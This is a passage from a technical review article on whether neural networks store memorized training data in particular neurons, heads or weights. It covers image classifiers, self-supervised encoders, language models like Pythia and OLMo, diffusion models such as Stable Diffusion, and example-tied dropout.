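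A greedy search, which takes the best single step each time, can also miss the smallest set of units. Suppose two units back each other up, so that removing either one does nothing but removing both changes the answer. The search may pass over them and remove four others instead. The count is an upper limit on the smallest number of units whose removal changes an answer, and removing a completely different set might change it too. If ordinary images have more such backups, the search may overestimate their counts by more, which would exaggerate the difference between 5.1 and 15.7.

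### Comparisons that could settle it

The most useful control would compare mislabeled images with correctly labeled ones for which the network's answer has the same lead. If the mislabeled images still needed fewer removals, their support would be more concentrated. A second control would remove the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers. Networks that have memorized false labels are more sensitive to random damage, so we need to know how often removing five random channels would change the same answers. Maini and colleagues report neither control, and no later study of classifiers seems to have matched images by their lead.

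In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained a new piece of information into a small set of a language model's weights and checked whether localization methods identified those weights. In a separate test, they removed the neurons that a method had identified and measured how much of a memorized text the model lost. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the 2023 results show that removing the identified neurons often affects other memorized texts as well, so such neurons are not specific to one memory.

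Changing a model's answer by editing one part of the model is also poor evidence that the answer was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a method that disrupts a language model's input, then restores the original activations in different layers to see which ones bring a fact back. If these layers are where the fact is stored, editing it should work best there. But the tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

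### Correctly labeled but unusual images

Maini and colleagues used the search on mislabeled images, and two studies from 2025 looked for similar units responsible for memorizing unusual but correctly labeled images. Both 2025 studies used datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. A network that relies on the clue may have to memorize the minority images, where the clue gives the wrong answer.

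*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) repeated the search on a ResNet-50 trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of the training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a clue to hair color. The paper compared 100 images of blond men with 100 from the other groups. Changing the network's answer took considerably fewer units for the blond men, as it had for mislabeled images. But the gender clue also favors "not blond" for these men, so the correct answer probably scores only slightly higher than the wrong one.

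A further result is harder to explain by small leads alone. Nanfack and Belilovsky removed the units they had found for each blond man and tested the network on new images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group improved in about 75% of cases. If the removed units had carried general evidence of blond hair, accuracy on other blond men should have fallen. The units may therefore have held something specific to the training images. However, this result needs to be compared with removing the same number of random units, since that might also have improved accuracy.

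*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of images instead of single ones. Its ResNet-50 had to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the type of bird. The researchers set one to three channels to zero, choosing those with the largest gradients or the largest weights. When they chose by gradient, training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points for birds on the wrong background, but by no more than 2.15 for birds on the usual one.

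You and colleagues conclude that a few critical neurons memorize the minority images. But even in training, the network classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly, compared with 97.3% of the landbirds on land. Many of the minority images were therefore probably close to the decision boundary, where almost any damage to the network could change the answer. The results for large weights also support this explanation, because that method picks the same channels for every group, yet the minority groups again changed more.

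However, altering the critical channels lowered training accuracy on the minority groups in nearly all their experiments, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the channels mattered more for images the network had seen. You and colleagues got similar results when they gave the critical channels small random weights instead of setting them to zero, but this didn't test whether altering other channels would have had the same effect.

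### Units that respond to one image

A self-supervised network learns from images without labels, so there is no label prediction to disrupt. Such a network, called an encoder, typically learns to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, therefore measured how strongly each unit prefers a single training image. Their score, UnitMem, is the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues with one image in place of a class. It is the difference between the unit's mean activation for altered copies of the image that activates it most and its mean activation for all other images, divided by the sum of those two means. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1.

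Wang and colleagues found high-scoring units in every layer, including the first. They also compared a self-supervised and a supervised ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-100. In the self-supervised network, most units preferred a single image more strongly than any class. In the supervised network, this preference was slightly more common in the early layers, but most units in the later layers preferred a class. The training goal affects how specialized units become, so results from classifiers may not carry over to encoders.

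However, a unit can score high even if it responds to more than one image. For example, a unit that responds equally to 50 out of 5,000 images and not at all to the others scores 0.98, because its mean activation over all images but one is about 1% of its maximum. Such a unit might detect a rare feature that the 50 images share. Still, the images that activated the highest-scoring units tended to be the most memorized according to a separate score, which compares encoders trained with and without an image.

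Wang and colleagues also trained a single unit of a ResNet-18 encoder on one image from the test set, then did the same with another unit. The UnitMem score rose for both. The score can therefore detect a memory that experimenters have put in one unit, but ordinary training may not store memories that way.

They also compared high-scoring units with random ones, which most of these studies did not do. They removed 10% of the units in a ResNet-9 encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output did after the removal.

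| Units removed | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Highest UnitMem | 49.2% | 61.3% | 47.3% |
| Random | 56.8% | 67.1% | 53.9% |
| Lowest UnitMem | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |

Removing the units with the highest scores hurt performance the most, even on datasets the encoder had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues expected this because earlier work had found that encoders need memorization to do well on later tasks. But removing units that detect rare, useful features would have the same effect. The test measures how useful the units are in general, not whether removing them makes the encoder forget a particular image.

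### Splitting a network in two

If some neurons memorize and others generalize, we should be able to separate the two groups. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, published in May 2026, attempts this with networks that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks have one hidden layer of up to 4,097 neurons and train on half of all possible sums, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong.

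Each hidden neuron has one list of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. In networks that have learned the rule, the weights in each list rise and fall like a wave as the number increases. If a neuron adds the wave for the first number to the wave for the second and squares the result, part of its output depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The wave in the answer weights then compares this sum with each possible answer. Many neurons with different frequencies add to each answer's score, and only the correct answer gets a large contribution from all of them. This solution is exact for networks that square their sums. The networks in the study instead turn negative sums into zero, and they learned something close to it.

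The researchers ranked neurons by two importance scores. One measures how wave-like a neuron's output weights are. It splits the weights into frequencies and adds up the squares of their shares, so it is 1 for a single frequency and 0.1 for ten equal ones. The other, neuron strength, doesn't assume any particular rule:

strength = max|*w*| × *φ*(max|*u*| + max|*v*|),

where *u* and *v* are the neuron's weights for the two numbers, *w* its weights for the answers, and *φ* the activation function. It estimates the most that a neuron can contribute to any answer. For addition, the two scores largely agreed.

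To find the generalizing part, the researchers kept the highest-ranked neurons, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on correct sums held out of training. To find the memorizing part, they started from the bottom of the ranking and added neurons until those neurons alone reproduced a chosen share of the false answers. In wide enough networks, the two parts shared no neurons. The generalizing part was more accurate on new sums than the whole network, especially with little label noise, and it shrank as the noise increased.

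This separation is less clean than it looks. The two groups come from opposite ends of one ranking, so they cannot overlap if both are small enough. The result shows that the weaker neurons can produce most of the false answers without the strongest ones, but the strongest may also contribute to the false answers, and the weaker ones to the rule.

A second method shows that neurons outside the generalizing part also contain some of the rule. The researchers kept every neuron but only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, this could raise accuracy on new sums to almost 100%, far more than selecting neurons did. The remaining frequencies mostly reproduced the false answers. Keeping only the generalizing neurons and then filtering them improved accuracy much less than filtering the whole network. Many neurons therefore seem to hold both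 part of the rule and part of the memorized answers.

A similar filter worked on a transformer trained on the same kind of task. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced the share of false training answers the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training sums fell only from 100% to 98.1%. But this method requires knowing the form of the rule, which we don't know for tasks such as recognizing a frog.

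### How a shared neuron can hold a memory

Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it does, so the effect may have little to do with memorization. *Reason to Rote* avoids this problem by comparing each neuron with its earlier state. The researchers restored activations in the addition network to their values from before memorization, both for whole layers and for one neuron at a time. If restoring a neuron made the false answer much weaker, the change in that neuron had contributed to the memory.

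As a control, the researchers replaced a whole layer's activations with those for another, randomly chosen mislabeled problem. Even this had little effect on false or correct answers when done in the lower layers, but it did affect them in the higher layers.

The memories also drew on several parts of the input. Two important attention heads in the first layer, which pass information between positions in the text, read the thousands digits of the numbers to be added, and two others read the hundreds digits. Disabling the thousands-digit heads badly damaged the network's ability to find the correct first digit but weakened the memorized answers less. Disabling the hundreds-digit heads weakened the memorized answers about as much but had little effect on correct addition. If each memory had been a table entry that the network could find only with the complete problem, disabling either pair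 should have weakened the memorized answers much more.

A search based on ablation can miss some of these changes. When the model memorized the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most important neuron's activation fell to 0.18. Setting it to zero would therefore change little and probably leave the false answer in place. Restoring its earlier activation does weaken the false answer, because this memory partly consists of the neuron being almost inactive when it would normally be active.

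## Are memorized texts and images stored in particular parts of generative models?

Some of the boldest claims that memorization is localized are about generative models, including one that traces copied images to single neurons. We might expect the memory to be spread over more of the network than in a classifier, because a generative model can reproduce a whole page of text or a whole photograph, which contains far more information than the label a classifier memorizes for an image.

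### Measuring verbatim memorization

To test whether a language model has memorized a passage, researchers give it the beginning, called the prefix, and check whether it reproduces what follows word for word. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used a prefix of 50 tokens and counted the passage as memorized if the model's next 50 tokens were all correct. Eichin and colleagues used 32 tokens for both the prefix and the continuation. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tried prefixes of 8 to 64 tokens from each passage and recorded the longest correct continuation.

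Exact match is a fragile measure of memorization. If an edit to the model leaves each of 32 tokens with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the model reproduces the whole continuation only 19% of the time (0.95³²). The passage then seems mostly forgotten, although the model still gets nearly every token right. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized by the same models, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. Chang and colleagues allowed near matches and counted the share of correct tokens.

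Results also depend on whether the model has to continue from its own output. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, first supplied the correct preceding text at every step and found 6,831 continuations that the model seemed to have memorized. When the model had to generate them from the prefix alone, only 634 were close enough to the original to count, under a somewhat stricter threshold.

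Even a perfect match does not prove that the model stored the text. In a sample from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, Huang and colleagues found that 94% of the memorized sequences occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They examined the rest by hand. More than half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prefix. Others were variants of more common texts or followed patterns such as ordered numbers. The model could produce some of these sequences before it had seen them in training.

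Researchers usually measure image memorization with the SSCD score, which compares two images using a network trained to detect copies. A generated image counts as a copy if it scores above 0.7 against a training image. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel, while in template memorization it copies only part of the image, such as the background or an object, and varies the rest.

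Reciting a passage is different from knowing a fact. A model that knows the capital of Ireland can answer the question in many phrasings, while a model that has memorized a passage about Dublin may need its exact opening words to recite it. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that memorizing a text that states a fact implies memorizing the fact, though only in a low-level form. But a model can learn the fact from many texts without memorizing any of them. Chang and colleagues describe earlier work in which amplifying a few neurons made a model more likely to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". That result concerns a single word, so it doesn't show where a model stores a passage of 50 tokens.

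### Neurons that trigger copied images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called the text embedding, which guides this process through cross-attention layers. These layers calculate

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*,

where the queries *Q* come from the image, the keys *K* and values *V* come from the text, and *d* is a scaling factor. The keys determine how much attention each part of the image pays to each word, and the values determine what information it receives.

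Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for memories in the value layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, using 500 prompts known to trigger copies. Their method, NeMo, works on one prompt at a time:

1. Start from several different noise images and compare the model's first denoising steps. For a memorized prompt these steps are unusually similar, because they all lead to the same picture.
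2. Switch off the neurons whose activations are most unusual for this prompt, starting with those at least five standard deviations from their average on ordinary prompts. Lower this limit, and add the most active neurons in each layer, until the first steps are no more similar than for ordinary prompts.
3. Switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then individually. Keep only those whose return makes the steps too similar again.

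The median number of neurons was 4 for verbatim copies and 21 for template copies. Without the third step, the medians would have been 26.5 and 674.5. A single neuron was enough for 28 prompts, and two-thirds of the verbatim prompts needed five or fewer, but about a third of the template prompts needed 50 or more. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the median SSCD score of verbatim prompts from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The search for individual neurons in image classifiers lacked this random-neuron control.

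Some neurons were involved in many memorized prompts. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Such neurons seemed unnecessary for ordinary images, though, since switching off up to 750 of the neurons found by NeMo hardly changed the quality of images for other prompts.

A neuron in a value layer supplies only one number for each token in the prompt, which is far too little to describe a photograph, so the details must come from other weights. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe these neurons as triggers for copying, which other parts of the network carry out. Removing a trigger makes the image harder to reproduce but leaves its details in the other weights.

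### Pruned images can come back

The same five researchers and Antoni Kowalczuk later tested whether the images were still in the model in *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026). They permanently removed the weights chosen by NeMo or by Wanda, another pruning method, then searched for text embeddings that would still produce the memorized images. These embeddings need not correspond to any written prompt. The table shows the share of images for which at least one of ten attempts produced a copy.

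| Model | Treatment | Original prompts | Altered embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | none | 98% | – |
| | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| | fine-tuning of all weights | – | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | none | 100% | – |
| | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| | Wanda | 0% | 53% |
| | fine-tuning of all weights | – | 6% |

An embedding contains many numbers, so a long enough search could put a description of the image into the embedding. To check, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search for images that the model had not memorized, and it produced almost no copies. The search needed more than ten times as many steps to reproduce these images reliably. The pruned models therefore still contained information about the memorized images.

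Kowalczuk and colleagues went further and argued that these memories are not local at all. They had three kinds of evidence:

- **Embeddings.** For one memorized image, they started 100 searches from random points and found 100 embeddings that triggered it. These were spread even more widely than their starting points.
- **Activations.** Different embeddings for the same image produced activations about as varied as the prompts for different memorized images did.
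- **Weights.** NeMo and Wanda often chose different weights when given different embeddings for the same image. The two methods also disagreed about which layers were involved.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Activations in a value layer are a fixed linear function of the text embedding, so widely spread embeddings should produce different activations there, wherever the image is stored. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found similar variation in the rest of the network, which is more informative. The two pruning methods are bound to disagree somewhat, because NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches fully connected ones. Many triggers could still lead to a single storage location that neither method examines.

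To remove the memorized images, they fine-tuned the whole model. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that still triggered a memorized image and trained the model to respond with similar pictures that were not copies. They also included ordinary training images to preserve its other abilities. After five epochs, they could recover almost none of the memorized images, and image quality was slightly better than before. Fine-tuning every weight can remove a memory wherever it is stored, so this success does not prove that the memories were spread throughout the model. The more limited methods provide better evidence that they were. Fine-tuning only small added matrices failed, and pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the memories but badly damaged the model.

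### From neurons to attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, defended localization in November 2026 with a larger unit. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which calculate attention separately. Image generators of this kind run both with and without the prompt at each step, so Lian and colleagues could compare a head's attention in the two cases. Their score is

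*S* = 1 − cos(*A*ₚ, *A*₀),

where *A*ₚ is the head's attention pattern with the prompt and *A*₀ is its pattern with an empty one. A score of 0 means that the prompt makes no difference to where the head attends. For memorized images, a few heads in the first four of 16 layers had unusually high scores.

Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers substantially reduced copying. Weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Lian and colleagues then used a gentler method that removes only the part of a head's output that depends on the prompt. The next table shows the results of applying it to different layers. "Copying" is the SSCD score, and "prompt match" measures how well the picture fits the prompt.

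| Layers changed | v1.4 copying | v1.4 prompt match | v2.0 copying | v2.0 prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0–3 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4–7 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 8–11 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 12–15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 4–15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| all | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The first four layers matter most, but in v1.4, changing all the other layers also reduced copying by more than half, though the images matched their prompts less well than after changing the first four. As Lian and colleagues point out, a change to an early layer also affects everything after it, so it may have a large effect even if later layers store the image.

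The chosen heads contained 61.4% of the neurons that NeMo had identified, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers. Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has eight heads of equal size, so if Lian and colleagues chose three per layer, as in their main experiments, random heads would contain 37.5% of the neurons on average. The overlap is therefore better than chance, but part of it arises because each head contains so many neurons.

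The study does not meet the tests in *Finding Dori*. Lian and colleagues used only ordinary prompts, so we don't know whether altered embeddings would bring the images back. Their method might resist some of these embeddings better than pruning does, because it chooses the heads separately for each input. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so the memorized images remain in the model, and anyone who runs the model can switch the protection off. The evidence for newer architectures is also limited, since only 32 of the 500 prompts still produced sufficiently similar images in Stable Diffusion 3.

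Memorization may also be easier to see in how an image develops than in where the network stores it. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 4,096 photographs of faces and measured how small changes to the unfinished image affected the model's output. At some point during generation, the output became especially sensitive to changes in one direction, then similarly sensitive to changes in the others. Both effects were stronger when the result was a copy of a training photograph. After this point, small disturbances rarely diverted the process from the memorized image. If many different embeddings can lead to this point, that could explain why Kowalczuk and colleagues found triggers almost everywhere.

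### Planting a memory in known weights

To test whether a search for memorized text finds the right weights, Chang and colleagues planted memories in weights they had chosen. They used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models, two versions of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, had been trained on older text.

A fully connected block in these models outputs the sum of its neurons' contributions. Each contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by a list of outgoing weights, called its output vector. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues picked a small random set of neurons across all layers and trained only their output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then scored a localization method by the share of these neurons it found.

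The second benchmark tests a method by removing the neurons it chose for a passage that the model memorized during ordinary training. The five methods tested include one that removes neurons one at a time and two that learn which neurons a model can do without. Both benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order. The planted memories are therefore a useful test of the methods, even though ordinary training may not store a passage in so few places.

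With the best method, removing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage on average. The model has 32 layers with 16,384 such neurons each, so 0.5% is about 2,600 neurons, many more than the handful that NeMo found for most verbatim images. The localization is also imprecise because the model still remembered more than 40% of the tokens after these neurons were removed.

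### Heads that read the prefix

Stoehr and colleagues examined GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer language model with 125 million weights. They compared 442 memorized paragraphs with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most the first ten tokens of the continuation right. Replacing single tokens in the prefix with random ones disrupted the memorized continuations less than the others on average, but replacing a few distinctive words had a large effect. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens.

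They then looked for weights whose gradients were large for memorized paragraphs. These paragraphs had more of their gradient in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. They also trained the model to forget memorized paragraphs while preserving its other output. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as changing all of them, while changing a random 0.1% did not work. The weights with the largest gradients were not all in one place.

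An attention head in the second layer stood out. It attended most to rare words, and the correlation between its attention and a word's frequency rank was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. However, the head did this in paragraphs generally, not just in memorized ones, so it may pick out informative words for many purposes. Another method, which swapped activations between the original and altered prefixes, identified different components.

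In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues found a similar role for single heads. In Pythia models with up to one billion weights, disabling one attention head stopped the model from reciting the sampled passages. They also stopped recitation in the one-billion-weight model by setting a tiny share of its weights to zero, mostly in attention layers. The paper gives this share as 0.00002, which is one weight in 50,000 if the figure is a fraction and not a percentage. The model's loss on passages it had not memorized rose only slightly.

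Eichin and colleagues chose weights that had contributed to memorizing a whole group of passages, and removing them affected the whole group. This doesn't show where any one passage is stored. Removing an attention head that helps the model use any long prefix would also affect the whole group, even if the passages were stored elsewhere. They also measured forgetting by exact matches, which can overstate how much the model forgot.

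### How memories form and survive

To see when models memorized text, Eichin and colleagues compared memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer. As controls, they used similar passages that the final model had not memorized. In the one-billion-weight model, the loss on frequent memorized passages diverged from the loss on the controls after 256 steps, and the loss on rare ones did so after 1,000, both less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. It was still learning basic grammar during this period, so memorization overlapped with learning general rules.

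To see what strengthened or weakened a memory, they split the effect of each training update on a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment).

Sensitivity measures how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. An update strengthens the memory if its alignment is positive and weakens it if negative.

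Updates from the passage itself had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the controls. But updates from other training data tended to weaken the memories of frequent passages, especially in the lowest layers, which may be why the model had to be trained on them repeatedly. Those updates hardly affected the memories of rare passages, possibly because these lay in directions that other texts did not use. If so, two passages that a model reproduces equally well may be stored in different ways. These results are approximate because the saved models lacked some of the information needed to reconstruct the original updates.

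### What general language ability contributes

Huang and colleagues questioned whether a model must store a passage in a dedicated place to recite it. They continued training Pythia models from saved checkpoints, with and without a few new passages inserted in the training data, so the two resulting models differed only in whether they had seen these passages. The passages came from web pages published after the original training data was collected.

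After seeing a passage once in a batch of 128 examples, far fewer than the 1,024 used in the original training, the 6.9-billion-weight model could recite at most about 12 tokens. With repeated exposure, later checkpoints recited longer stretches than earlier ones. Models also usually memorized ordinary passages better than the same passages with their tokens in random order, because a model that has already learned how sentences work has less to store. This suggests that memorizing involves more than attaching text to a unique label, since the shuffled passages are more distinctive and should otherwise have been at least as easy to memorize.

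Huang and colleagues tested which recited words depended on the prefix. They replaced the model's internal state at one prefix token with its state for an unrelated text, and checked whether the next recited word changed. They repeated this for every prefix token and layer. Some words changed, but others stayed the same whichever token's state they replaced. The opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, for example, includes a word of each kind. They conclude that the prefix triggers some of the words and that the model produces the rest using its ordinary language ability.

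This makes it unlikely that the whole text is stored in one place, but a small trigger is still possible. A word that does not depend on the prefix may still depend on a memorized link to the words just before it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, methods for making models forget often left memorized text recoverable while making the models worse at language, as we would expect if recitation and general ability share the same weights.

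### Changing what a neuron contributes

Hakimi and colleagues changed neurons' output vectors instead of setting the neurons to zero. An edited neuron stays active for the same inputs but no longer supports the memorized word. For each position they edited, they selected up to five layers whose output favored that word, then up to five neurons in each layer, for at most 25 candidates.

Their main version makes at most five changes per passage. They tested it on the 634 passages memorized by OLMo-7B, an open language model. For each passage, they generated 21 continuations of the prefix in different ways and counted the passage as recoverable if any continuation came close to the original. After the edit, 24.45% of the passages were recoverable, compared with 32.02% for REVS, an earlier method that made about 376 changes per passage. When their method could make up to 20 changes per passage,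 2.05% were recoverable. Setting neurons to zero worked much less well.

However, an edit can fail even if it targets the right neurons, because its success also depends on the word. Words with similar output weights are hard to change separately, so the edit achieves only a fraction *c* of the intended change. At the strength Hakimi and colleagues used, it multiplies the neuron's support for the word by 1 − 21*c*. If *c* is 0.03, 37% of the support remains, but if *c* is 0.2, the support becomes strong opposition. In a version that edited only one position, all 28 passages with *c* below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with *c* of at least 0.2.

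The edits also affected other text. When Hakimi and colleagues tested contexts that required the same words, the five-change version damaged 19.3% of them, compared with 4.1% for REVS. Editing 100 passages in succession raised the model's perplexity from 16.6 to about 69, while REVS raised it by only about 2. On three other models, REVS left fewer passages recoverable. Hakimi and colleagues do not claim that their method removes the underlying information.

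More than 80% of the changes Hakimi and colleagues made were in the last eight layers, although Stoehr and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorization in lower layers. These findings may be compatible, because Hakimi and colleagues select layers that directly favor the next word, and a word usually becomes readable late in the network. Gradients can also reveal earlier layers that recognize the prefix.

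### Where the answer depends on the test

Researchers can usually find a small part of a generative model that it needs to reproduce a memorized text or image from a particular prompt. This part can be one neuron in Stable Diffusion, one attention head in small language models, or thousands of neurons in Pythia-6.9B, though these only partly account for a passage. These numbers don't measure how localized memorization is on a common scale, because some studies looked for the parts involved in one memorized item and others for parts shared by many. Larger models may also have more alternative ways to produce the same output, but no study has applied the same search and test to all these models.

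Edits that seem to remove memorized content look less effective when tests allow other inputs or other ways of generating text. NeMo seemed to remove four-fifths of the memorized images, but nearly all of them returned when Kowalczuk and colleagues tried other embeddings. For the five-change edit of OLMo-7B, the share of recoverable passages rose from 14.5% when only the most probable continuation was counted to 24.5% when all 21 continuations were. After the curvature-based edit of OLMo-2, some text also partly returned when the prompts changed position. There is therefore good evidence for local triggers but only weak evidence that a whole text or image is stored locally. All of these methods have to find memorized content after training, a problem that "memorization sinks" try to avoid by setting neurons aside for memorized text from the start.

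## Can training confine memorization to neurons chosen in advance?

Before training a network, we can choose which neurons will hold what it memorizes, then remove those neurons afterwards. This avoids having to search the finished network for them. Maini and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a method called example-tied dropout, which gives each training example a fixed set of neurons instead of switching neurons off at random, as ordinary dropout does.

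### How example-tied dropout works

Before training, the method divides the units of each layer into two groups. A fraction *p*gen are shared and active for every example, and the rest form a pool for memorization. Each training example gets a small set of units from this pool, which are active when the network trains on that example. The size of the set depends on a second fraction, *p*mem. After training, the whole pool is set to zero, and the shared units classify images on their own.

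Suppose a layer has ten units, of which units 1 to 3 are shared. A photograph of a frog is falsely labeled "truck" and is assigned units 5 and 8 from the pool. When the network trains on this photograph, units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 work as usual and the other five output zero. The network predicts "frog", so the loss is high, and gradient descent changes the weights of the five active units to raise the score for "truck". The photograph has no effect on the weights of the inactive units.

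The network then trains on a hundred correctly labeled frogs, each assigned a random pair of units from the pool. All of them push units 1 to 3 back toward "frog", but units 5 and 8 are each active for only about 29 of them. Over many epochs, the link to "truck" therefore builds up in units 5 and 8. At test time, units 4 to 10 output zero for every image, so when the network is given the same photograph again, only the shared units respond and it outputs "frog".

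Images have to share the units in the pool because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a layer has far fewer channels. Each image has its own combination of units, but with *p*mem = 0.2, each unit in the pool is active for about 10,000 images or more.

### What the network loses without the pool

Maini and colleagues applied the method to every layer of a ResNet-9, using 10% label noise. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the pool.

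| Dataset | Pool | Correctly labeled training images | Mislabeled training images (false label) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| | off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| | off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| House numbers | on | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| | off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

The few false labels that remain may be chance errors rather than memories. Each false label is one of nine wrong classes, so a network that had never seen these labels would still give them in about one-ninth of its errors. At the error rates on test images, chance alone would produce 1.9% on CIFAR-10, 0.1% on MNIST and 1.2% on house numbers, close to the measured values. The shared units therefore produced hardly any memorized false labels, although a probe might have found weaker traces of them.

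The shared units still memorized some correctly labeled images. With the pool off, the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1 percentage points more accurate on correctly labeled training images than on new ones, compared with 20.6 points with the pool on. One possible reason is that a false label conflicts with the other images of the same kind, so training on those images removes it from the shared units. The correct label of an unusual image conflicts less with other images.

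Most of the correctly labeled images that the network could no longer classify were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset. Feldman and Zhang found that networks have to memorize these kinds of images. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 still rose, probably because losing the false labels helped more than losing the unusual images hurt.

Limiting the number of active units is not enough to prevent memorization. Maini and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary dropout, which fitted 99.5% of the false labels, and a sparse network with only 40% of its weights, which fitted 99.8%. Example-tied dropout also lets the network memorize the false labels during training, but this memorization is easy to remove because each image always uses the same units.

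The size of the shared group involves a trade-off. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with the pool off and *p*mem = 0.2.

| Shared fraction of units | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labeled training images | 86.9% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| False labels still predicted | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 6.9% |

A larger shared group preserves more correct answers but also more false ones. The paper gives the shared fraction for its main result as 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another, but the two settings perform almost equally well.

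These experiments show that training can be designed to confine memorization to chosen neurons. Because the experimenters decided where the memories would go, the results don't show that ordinary training also makes memories local.

### Mixed results in other networks

Nanfack and Belilovsky applied a version of the method to larger networks, ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. Their datasets contain correctly labeled minority examples, such as blond men, instead of planted errors. On the celebrity photographs, test accuracy for the worst-performing group was about 45% with the pool on and about 80% with it off. Across five datasets, their method raised this accuracy by 2 to 20 percentage points over ordinary training. The method was again less effective with more shared units. With *p*mem = 0.1, accuracy for the worst-performing group of celebrity photographs fell from 71.7% to 56.1%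 as the shared fraction rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Nanfack and Belilovsky assume that the shared units memorize less but did not test this, so the gains may have another cause.

Example-tied dropout failed in the small language models of *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*. One model learned to continue number sequences in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before, with a remainder taken to keep the numbers small. Some training sequences contained random errors. The method cut the model's recitation of these faulty sequences from 34.7% to zero, but accuracy on new, correct sequences fell from 97.0% to 41.6%. On Wikipedia text, recitation also fell to zero, but perplexity became infinite, making the model useless. The paper tested three sizes for the example-specific group and does not establish why the models failed. The shared units may have come to depend on units that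 were missing at test time.

### Why a strict division fails

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studies this kind of dependence in language models. Its goal is a model that learns from repeated texts without storing their exact wording.

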